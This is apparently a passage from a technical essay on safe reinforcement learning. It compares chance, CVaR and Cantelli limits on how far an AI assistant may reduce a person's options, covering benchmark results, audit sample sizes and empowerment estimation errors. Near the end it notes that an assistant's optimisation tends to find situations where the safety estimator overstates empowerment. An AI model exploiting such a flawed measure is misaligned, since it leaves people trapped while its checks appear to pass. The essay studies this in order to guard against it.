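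In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery. PointGoal is a version of the navigation task. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small frozen lake where icy tiles add to the cost. Each method had 30 training runs per environment. The table gives averages over the second half of training. A run counts as reliable if its breach rate over that period was at most 2 per cent.

| Environment | Method | Breach rate | Reliable runs | Reward |
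|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO, indicator | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO, CVaR | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO, indicator | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CPPO, CVaR | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
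| IcyLake | CPO, indicator | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPPO, CVaR | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest breach rate in every environment, which Tangri and Calliess attribute partly to the strict bound and partly to steadier estimates. But it earned only about 6 per cent of an unconstrained algorithm's reward on EcoAnt and PointGoal, and two-thirds on IcyLake. The unconstrained algorithm earned 1,321 on EcoAnt, 69 on PointGoal and 1.0 on IcyLake, with breaches in 31 to 69 per cent of episodes.

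It is harder to tell how much a stricter floor reduces reward by comparing the constrained methods with each other. A policy that met the CVaR limit would breach in at most 2 per cent of episodes, but CPPO breached in 4.5 to 35.4 per cent, so on average it missed the limit it was supposed to enforce. The indicator method earned two and a half times as much reward as Canary on EcoAnt, but it had fifteen times as many breaches. A fair comparison would hold the breach rate equal. CVaR-CPO on PointGoal comes closest, with the same share of reliable runs as Canary and 60 per cent more reward, but its reward varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. On EcoAnt, CPPO earned less reward than Canary and breached far more often, so a looser rule doesn't always allow more help in practice.

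### The rule, the approximation and the optimiser

When help falls after a designer adds a tail limit, the limit itself may be the cause. In the furniture example, moving from the average floor to the 1 per cent chance rule lowers the reward from 4 to 3.33, and no algorithm can avoid this loss. To recover the lost reward, the designer has to accept more collapses or find a better way of carrying furniture.

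Using CVaR as a convenient substitute for a limit on how often collapses happen can cause a further loss, here a drop from 3.33 to 3.11. That loss is unnecessary if the designer cares only about the frequency of collapses. If their depth matters too, CVaR is the rule the designer wants, and the 0.22 units are part of what must be given up to satisfy it.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put a limit on this kind of loss. They replace a chance rule over N steps with an average rule strict enough to guarantee it, under which the expected share of safe steps must be at least 1 − α/N. If the learner can represent every policy, the replacement loses at most

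λα(N − 1)/N

in reward, where λ is the price that the stricter average rule puts on the share of safe steps. The loss is therefore small when the average rule is easy to meet. In their tests, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal past obstacles, and at the same level of safety, training on the breach probability directly generally earned more than training on the average.

Approximations can also be too lenient. On EcoAnt, the cost limit was typically about six standard deviations above Canary's mean cost. If costs followed a bell curve, about one episode in a billion would exceed the limit, but roughly one in 500 did. Tetteh and Fleming tried a method that assumes a bell curve. On Hopper, the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 180, against a limit of 25. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that approximating the tail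 with learned quantiles also failed to keep policies within a CVaR limit.

The optimiser is a third possible cause, because it can stop before finding the best policy the approximation allows. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian with a lower cost target earned 1,693 and OQ-SAC earned 2,868. Both met the same tail limit, so the limit can't explain the gap, though the SAC-Lagrangian figure comes from a single run.

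Tangri and Calliess separated the effect of the approximation from that of the optimiser by checking whether finished policies met the Cantelli condition. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, none of the 60 Canary runs met it, but 56 kept their breach rate within 2 per cent. Their safety margin came entirely from the looseness of the inequality. On IcyLake, 22 of 30 runs met the condition by a wide margin, so the optimiser had missed reward that even this strict bound would have allowed.

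A designer can recover some of this reward by loosening the setting and measuring the true breach rate on fresh episodes. In IcyLake tests at different settings, Canary's breach rate was a quarter to a half of the rate Tangri and Calliess had set. A designer who wants at most 1 per cent could therefore try setting 2 per cent. The inequality would then no longer guarantee the 1 per cent limit, so the designer would have to rely on the measured rate.

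### Useful episodes that keep options open

Tetteh and Fleming's question of how often an episode can be both useful and safe also applies to human empowerment, although the percentages of lost return from running robots don't carry over. If there is a route round the outside of the building, the assistant can move furniture and leave every door open in nearly all episodes. If everything has to go through one narrow doorway, hardly any episode can be both useful and safe, and a strict floor may stop the assistant from doing the job.

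In some kinds of assistance, helping people and preserving their options may coincide. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) argues that empowering help is broadly useful because it quickly brings people to states where they have many choices. Its assistant completes predictable text, such as boilerplate code, and leaves important design decisions to the person. A floor on the person's options might barely limit how much such an assistant can help. But the argument concerns an assistant that tries to increase empowerment, so it isn't evidence about one that pursues another task under a floor.

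Before training with any limit, a designer could run an ordinary assistant in simulation and record, for each episode, how much of the task it finished and how low the person's empowerment fell. Many episodes that did well on both measures would be encouraging, but the designer would also need to look at how bad the remaining episodes were, as the case with two hazards illustrates.

### When doing nothing leaves someone trapped

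The navigation robots could have stayed safe by ceasing to do the task, although the algorithms didn't find this solution. Tetteh and Fleming judge safety and return together because a policy can lower its cost this way. This fallback may not exist under a floor on empowerment. Suppose the person in the corridor uses a wheelchair and relies on the assistant to open the doors. An assistant that does nothing causes no accidents, so its cost would be zero under a limit on the harm done by its actions. But the person has no options, so the assistant breaches the floor from the first step. Stopping halfway can be just as bad, since a robot that freezes while carrying a wardrobe through the only exit blocks it.

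A stricter floor can therefore require more help instead of less. The assistant may have to leave the furniture and open doors, which lowers its task reward but benefits the person in the wheelchair. Who loses help depends on whose task it is. If the person in the wheelchair wanted the furniture moved, they give up some of that help in exchange for having doors opened, but if somebody else wanted it moved, that person gets less help because of the floor.

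The missing fallback also matters for training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, its method keeps every intermediate policy close to its limit if the first policy is safe. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks towards that level. Both results assume that an acceptable update exists at every step. When there isn't one, the algorithm only tries to reduce the violation, as CPO and Canary do. A safe first policy is easy to find for a drone that must avoid collisions, because it can stay on the ground. For the person in the wheelchair, a safe first policy already has to open doors reliably. If no policy can meet the floor, the algorithm may keep trying to raise the person's empowerment and never return to the furniture.

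The designer would therefore have to build a fallback and test it before training begins. The fallback might be to put the load down away from the exits, open the doors and call somebody. The test should cover every situation where the assistant might need the fallback, including a power cut or a half-moved wardrobe, and the assistant should avoid situations where the fallback no longer works. Feasibility gating tries to learn from experience which situations to avoid, and its failure on PointGoal1 is a reason to specify them by hand where the exits are few and known. If the fallback still leaves the person below the floor in 2 per cent of episodes, a designer who wants a 1 per cent limit has to improve the fallback or change the building.

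## How well a tail limit can be learned and checked

A designer has to run a fallback many times to tell whether it leaves people below the floor in 1 per cent of episodes or 2 per cent, because breaches are rare either way. The designer also has to measure the person's empowerment in each run, and may measure it wrongly. Rare events and measurement errors affect the average, chance and CVaR rules very differently.

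### When every probability is known

With a complete finite model of the building, the person and the assistant, neither error arises. The only obstacle is computation, and it is small for a single quantity. Křetínský and Meggendorfer's polynomial-time result for CVaR also covers limits on the average, on the value-at-risk, or on all three together. In polynomial time, the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For scores that depend on where an episode ends, their method tries candidate values for the edge of the tail one at a time and solves a linear programme for each. There are at most as many candidates as final states.

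The proofs cover scores of this kind and long-run averages, but not discounted totals. They also cover a person's lowest empowerment in an episode if the augmented state tracks it, because the final state then contains the score.

Combining limits can make the policy more complicated. In one of their examples, one action always yields 5, and another yields 10 with probability 90 per cent and otherwise nothing. If the average must be at least 6 and the worst 5 per cent of outcomes must average at least 2, neither action meets both limits alone, so the policy has to randomise. Choosing the sure action with probability 75 per cent gives an average of 6 and a tail average of 2.5.

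With several people, the difficulty depends more on the type of limit. Limits on the average of final scores can still be handled in polynomial time however many people there are. CVaR limits are NP-hard in general, but for final scores they take polynomial time if the number of people is fixed. The same two actions show why CVaR limits can be hard. Over the worst 20 per cent of cases, both average 5 and every mixture of them averages less, so a limit of 5 forces the assistant to pick one. Enough of these forced choices can encode a logic puzzle that nobody knows how to solve quickly. For several value-at-risk limits on long-run averages, Křetínský and Meggendorfer knew of only an exponential algorithm, but they knew of no proof that the problem has to be hard.

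For one person, then, computation is a weak reason to prefer an average floor to a tail limit, and having to learn the probabilities gives stronger ones.

### Counting episodes without a breach

If breaches have probability p and episodes are independent, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1 per cent, that chance first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. An inspector who watches 299 episodes without a breach can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent. Claiming a rate below 0.1 per cent requires 2,995 episodes without a breach. If each episode is a day, the 299-episode audit lasts about ten months and the 2,995-episode audit lasts more than eight years.

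Many assistants that obey the rule would fail this test. Assistant C, which leaves the person with no options in 0.8 per cent of episodes, has only a 9 per cent chance of getting through 299 episodes without a breach. The inspector could allow a few breaches and watch for longer, but giving C a four-in-five chance of passing would take about 14,000 episodes, because the inspector has to distinguish 0.8 per cent from 1 per cent. An assistant with a rate of 0.1 per cent passes the original test 74 per cent of the time, so building in a wide margin may be easier than proving that a narrow one exists.

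The other rules need different amounts of evidence. Suppose every episode the inspector sees has 3 bits, but unseen episodes could still collapse to zero. An average floor of 2.5 bits allows collapses in a sixth of episodes, so 17 episodes without a collapse are enough for 95 per cent confidence. A CVaR limit of 1 bit on the worst 1 per cent allows collapses in only 0.67 per cent of episodes, so the same confidence takes 448 episodes, about 50 per cent more than the 299 needed for the chance rule.

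These figures assume that the policy doesn't change and that the audit resembles real use. An audit of three hundred summer days, for example, provides little evidence about winter storms. The figures also assume a single attempt. If a designer audits twenty policies that each breach in exactly 1 per cent of episodes, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

Simulating dangerous conditions can shorten the audit considerably. If collapses happen only in storms, and storms come on 2 per cent of days, the overall rate is below 0.1 per cent as long as collapses happen in fewer than 5 per cent of storms. An inspector can establish that with 59 simulated storms and no collapse, instead of 2,995 ordinary days. But the simulated storms have to be realistic, and the test doesn't cover collapses from causes that nobody thought to simulate.

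### Learning from ten episodes in a thousand

Training is more demanding than auditing. At every update, the algorithm has to estimate both how far the policy is from its limit and which changes would bring it closer. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced Canary, compares the noise in these estimates by their relative variance, the variance divided by the square of the true value. A relative variance of 1 means that the typical error is as large as the quantity itself. For a batch of N independent episodes, the relative variance is proportional to

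- 1/(pN) for a count of breaches,
- 1/(αN) for CVaR,
- 1/(fN) for the Cantelli condition, which uses the mean and standard deviation of the cost.

Here p is the breach rate, α is the tail level and f is the share of episodes with a nonzero cost. Each denominator is the expected number of episodes that contribute to the estimate.

The first result can be checked from the variance of the observed breach rate, which is p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p² gives the squared relative error, (1 − p)/(pN). For C and a batch of 1,000 episodes, this is 0.124, so the typical error is about 35 per cent of the true rate, or 0.28 percentage points. This is larger than the 0.2-point gap between C's true rate and its limit. C would appear to break the rule in nearly one batch out of five, and the algorithm would then correct a fault that doesn't exist.

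A CVaR estimate at α = 1 per cent uses only the ten worst episodes in the same batch. The Cantelli condition uses every episode in which the person loses anything. If half the episodes in the batch involve some small loss, it uses 500, however small α is. Across 30 training runs on the small frozen lake, the breach and CVaR estimates became noisier as the allowance shrank, while the Cantelli estimate did not.

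Whether empowerment would benefit depends on what counts as a loss. If the designer counts every bit lost from a normal level of 3 bits, and the assistant often gets slightly in the way, f is large. If only a shortfall below the 1-bit floor counts, f equals the breach rate and the advantage disappears. The paper acknowledges that Cantelli loses its advantage when f is no larger than α. C is such a case either way, because it never causes small losses.

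The scaling also depends on several assumptions. The cost limit and the edge of the tail must both be above zero, and no positive fraction of episodes may lie exactly at the edge. Episodes that contribute to an estimate must not become much more variable as they become rarer. The two parts of the Cantelli condition must not nearly cancel. The policy's distance from its limit must stay in proportion to the part of the constraint that the algorithm estimates from samples. The analysis also assumes plain averages over episodes, whereas most practical algorithms also use critics, which are networks that predict later costs.

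For every policy, even without the assumption about variability, the gradient, which the algorithm uses to change the policy, has a relative variance of at least (1 − q)/(qN) in a batch of N episodes, where q is the share of episodes that contribute. At α = 0.1 per cent, a batch of 500 contains on average half an episode from the tail, so the noise in the CVaR gradient is larger than the gradient.

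The CVaR value is sometimes easier to estimate than its gradient. If a person's empowerment is spread evenly between 2 and 3 bits, the worst 1 per cent of episodes lie between 2 and 2.01 bits, and a few of them are enough to show that the tail average is well above 1 bit. Estimating the gradient, which is needed to improve the tail, still takes episodes from the tail. A limit can therefore be hard to train for even when it is easy to check for a finished policy.

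### What a bell curve misses

When rare events are scarce, fitting a bell curve to the ordinary ones and reading the tail off the curve can greatly understate how often a limit will be breached. The Canary policies on EcoAnt breached the limit about two million times as often as a bell curve would predict. On PointGoal, where the limit was typically five standard deviations above the mean cost, a bell curve understated the breach rate by a factor of about 30,000.

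The error is even larger for C. Its mean is 2.976 bits and its standard deviation is 0.267, so the 1-bit floor is 7.4 standard deviations below the mean. A bell curve predicts a breach about once in 14 trillion episodes, but C breaches the floor once in 125. Under the same curve, the average over the worst 1 per cent of episodes would be 2.26 bits, but it is actually 0.6. An inspector who relied on the bell curve would therefore pass C under almost any limit.

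Cantelli's inequality doesn't assume a bell curve, but it needs the true mean and standard deviation. In the 9 per cent of 299-episode audits in which C doesn't breach, every episode has 3 bits, so the estimated standard deviation is zero and so is the bound on the breach rate. No formula could detect C's collapses from these audits, because the data don't contain any.

### Estimating the bits

So far we have assumed that the inspector knows each person's empowerment exactly. In practice, the inspector has to estimate it. An overestimate is the dangerous error for a floor, because it hides a loss.

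The simplest method is to simulate many action sequences and count the different states in which the person ends up. In a world without randomness, the logarithm of that count never exceeds the true capacity, because the simulation can only miss states. In a world with randomness, the estimate can be far too high. The faulty doors from the first example sometimes send the person to a random room, so enough simulated attempts at a single door will reach all eight rooms. The count then gives 3 bits, although the true capacity is 0.78 bits.

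Computing mutual information from samples corrects for randomness only if there are enough samples. If every door leads to a random room, a person choosing between doors has no control, so the correct value is zero bits. But if the simulation tries each door only once, every door appears to have a definite destination, and the calculation gives an average of 2.25 bits. Trying each door a hundred times reduces the error to about 0.04 bits. Because small samples overestimate control, a person below the floor can appear to be above it.

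In Du and colleagues' AvE, the proxy that takes less compute is the variance of the final states. It isn't measured in bits and gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on capacity. A building with two rooms 20 metres apart has a variance of 100 square metres, while one with eight rooms in a row, one metre apart, has a variance of 5.25. The first building scores higher even though its capacity is 1 bit and the second's is 3. Random movement also raises the variance, as it does the count of final states.

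*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses contrastive learning. A network is given the person's action and several later states, and is trained to pick the state that actually followed the action. It can do better than chance only if the actions carry information about the future, so it can only guess when the person has no control. With K candidate states, log₂ K minus the network's average loss in bits is a lower bound on the mutual information between actions and later states, and therefore on capacity.

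The guarantee applies only to the expected loss on fresh data, so a network that has memorised its training examples can still produce an overestimate. The estimate also can't exceed log₂ K, or 3 bits with eight candidates. Most importantly for a floor, the guarantee covers only the average over all the situations in the data, so an average estimate of 2.9 bits doesn't guarantee even a tenth of a bit in the corridor during a storm. The lower bound no longer holds if a method uses the score for a single moment or subtracts one learned score from another.

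### How much information samples can certify

Could a better estimator guarantee that it never overstates empowerment? McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show that such a guarantee has a price. They consider any method whose result stays at or below the true mutual information with 99 per cent confidence, whatever the distribution. Given N samples, where N is at least 50, its result is almost always at most

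2 ln N + 5 nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. "Almost always" means with probability at least 96 per cent.

McAllester and Stratos's proof uses the birthday paradox. Among N samples from a very large set of rare states, no state is likely to appear twice. The same samples could have come from a set of only about N² states, which carries far less information. A method that must not overstate the information in the smaller set can't report more than that amount for the larger one, because the samples don't show which set they came from. The paper also corrects an earlier claim that a neural-network estimator called MINE needs only a polynomial number of samples, which it traces to a misapplied inequality.

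*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information requires a number of samples exponential in the mutual information. This is a serious problem for certifying large amounts of information, but it matters much less for a floor of 1 bit. With 50 samples, McAllester and Stratos's ceiling is already 18.5 bits, so their theorem doesn't rule out certifying 1 bit. The ceiling starts to matter when the window is long. A person with eight options at each of twenty steps has 60 bits, and certifying all 60 from samples alone would take at least 88 million samples.

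The theorem covers only methods that assume nothing about the distribution. A designer who knows that the corridor leads only to eight rooms can do better. McAllester and Stratos also propose estimating the two entropies in the formula for mutual information separately and subtracting one from the other. In their experiments, this gave more realistic results than methods based on lower bounds. But both estimates err upwards, so their difference can be too high or too low. An accurate estimate without a guarantee may be better for research, but a floor needs some protection against overestimates.

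### How an error passes through each rule

The effect of a measurement error depends on whether it is spread out or concentrated.

| Rule | Error of at most 0.1 bits in every episode | Average error of 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Moves by at most 0.1 bits | Moves by at most 0.01 bits |
| CVaR over the worst 1% | Moves by at most 0.1 bits | Can move by up to 1 bit |
| Probability of falling below 1 bit | Can move by any amount | Can move by any amount |

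The average and CVaR do better in the first column. If no episode's score is wrong by more than δ, neither figure is wrong by more than δ, because adding δ to every episode adds δ to both. The breach probability has no such bound. Assistant D leaves 0.9 bits in 3 per cent of its episodes, and an estimate a tenth of a bit too high would make it appear never to breach. If D instead left 1.0 bits in those episodes, an estimate a tenth of a bit too low would make it appear to breach in 3 per cent of episodes when it never did.

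A designer who knows δ can allow for it by counting every episode with a measured value below 1 + δ as a breach. With δ = 0.1, this catches D even when the estimate is too high. But this also rejects some assistants that keep people just above the floor.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average over the worst 1 per cent of episodes, is sensitive to errors in estimating empowerment, because it can magnify the average error a hundredfold. For example, an assistant might leave the person with 3 bits of empowerment in 99 per cent of episodes and none in the rest. If the estimator is correct except that it returns 1 bit for every collapse, its average error is only 0.01 bits, but the estimated tail average is 1 bit when the true value is zero. The assistant would then pass a limit that requires a tail average of at least 1 bit.

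The chance rule handles estimation errors better than the table suggests. With a floor of 1 bit, a complete collapse still counts as a breach even if the estimator returns 0.9 bits. C leaves people with either 3 bits or none, so errors of just under 1 bit wouldn't change its breach count, although they could raise its CVaR by more than half a bit. Such errors affect the breach count much only when many episodes lie close to the floor. This is another reason to use a chance rule for clear failures, such as a locked exit, and to put the floor in the gap between ordinary episodes and failures.

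Random noise lowers the score when the score is the lowest reading in an episode. Suppose a person's empowerment stays at 1.5 bits for 1,000 steps, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The lowest reading will typically be about 0.85 bits, so nearly every episode looks like a breach. These false alarms don't endanger the person, but they make the limit almost impossible to meet. Averaging each reading with its neighbours would remove most of them, but it would also hide short collapses. For example, one step at zero and nine at 3 bits average 2.7 bits.

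### Errors gather where people are trapped

An average error of 0.01 bits would be harmless if spread evenly, but the largest errors will probably occur when empowerment collapses, because an estimator learns mostly from ordinary situations. A blocked corridor looks much like an open one, and if the training data contain hardly any blocked corridors, the estimator is likely to treat both alike.

An extreme case is an estimator that returns 3 bits whatever its input. On episodes from C, it is exactly right 99.2 per cent of the time and has an average error of only 0.024 bits. But it gives C a breach rate of zero instead of 0.8 per cent and a tail average of 3 bits instead of 0.6. A designer should therefore check the estimator's accuracy in collapses as well as overall.

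Successful training makes a tail limit harder to learn and check. As the assistant learns to avoid collapses in empowerment, new data contains fewer examples of them for the estimator to learn from. The assistant also searches for policies with a high score, so if the estimator overstates empowerment in an unfamiliar situation that helps with the task, the search is likely to find it.

The designer can counter this by deliberately collecting examples of collapses in empowerment. In simulation, the designer can lock each door, disable the telephone and wedge the wardrobe in the exit, then compare the estimate with what the simulated person can do. A physical test, such as whether any exit opens, can provide a second check that doesn't depend on the network. Neither step helps if capacity is the wrong thing to measure, as in the switchboard example.

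### When several estimates disagree

Another safeguard is to train several estimators and check whether they disagree. Hou and colleagues do this for ordinary safety costs in BCPPO. They train five critics to predict later cost from the same experience, but each critic starts from different random weights and skips about a fifth of the samples in every update. During training, the method penalises each action by a fixed multiple of the spread between the critics' predictions. This penalty is a simplified form of a formula for pricing options.

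Hou and colleagues state that this spread is neither the probability of a tail event nor a bound on the error, and their tests support this. Across 223,607 moments from 300 episodes, using 15 finished policies, the correlation between disagreement and prediction error averaged −0.03. When they used disagreement to pick out the largest tenth of errors, it scored 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

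Disagreement was more useful for detecting gaps in the training data. Hou and colleagues removed a fifth of the situations, retrained the critics and checked whether they disagreed more in the missing region. On the same scale, disagreement scored 0.75 at identifying that region, compared with 0.59 for critics trained on an equally large random sample. When they removed a different region, the scores were 0.67 and 0.57. Adding noise to the training targets didn't account for the difference.

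This suggests treating disagreement between empowerment estimators as a reason to investigate. If five estimators give values from 0.4 to 3 bits for a half-blocked corridor, the designer knows that the corridor needs a direct test, and the assistant can stay out of it until then. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because five networks that have seen only open corridors may all return 3 bits for a locked one. In the BCPPO experiments, the critics' predictions had an average correlation of 0.92, so when one critic was wrong, the others often were too.

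The training penalty is also no substitute for a tail limit. It affects the policy only while the multiplier on average cost is above zero, which it was in 14 per cent of the logged updates overall and in 0.1 per cent on one of the five tasks. An assistant with a good average and a bad tail, like A, could therefore go through training without the penalty ever affecting it. In shorter runs, removing the penalty made the average tail cost slightly higher on one navigation task and slightly lower on another, with large differences between runs. If a designer wants disagreement to protect people when the average looks fine, the assistant has to respond to disagreement separately, for example by stopping at a safe point and asking somebody to check the exits.
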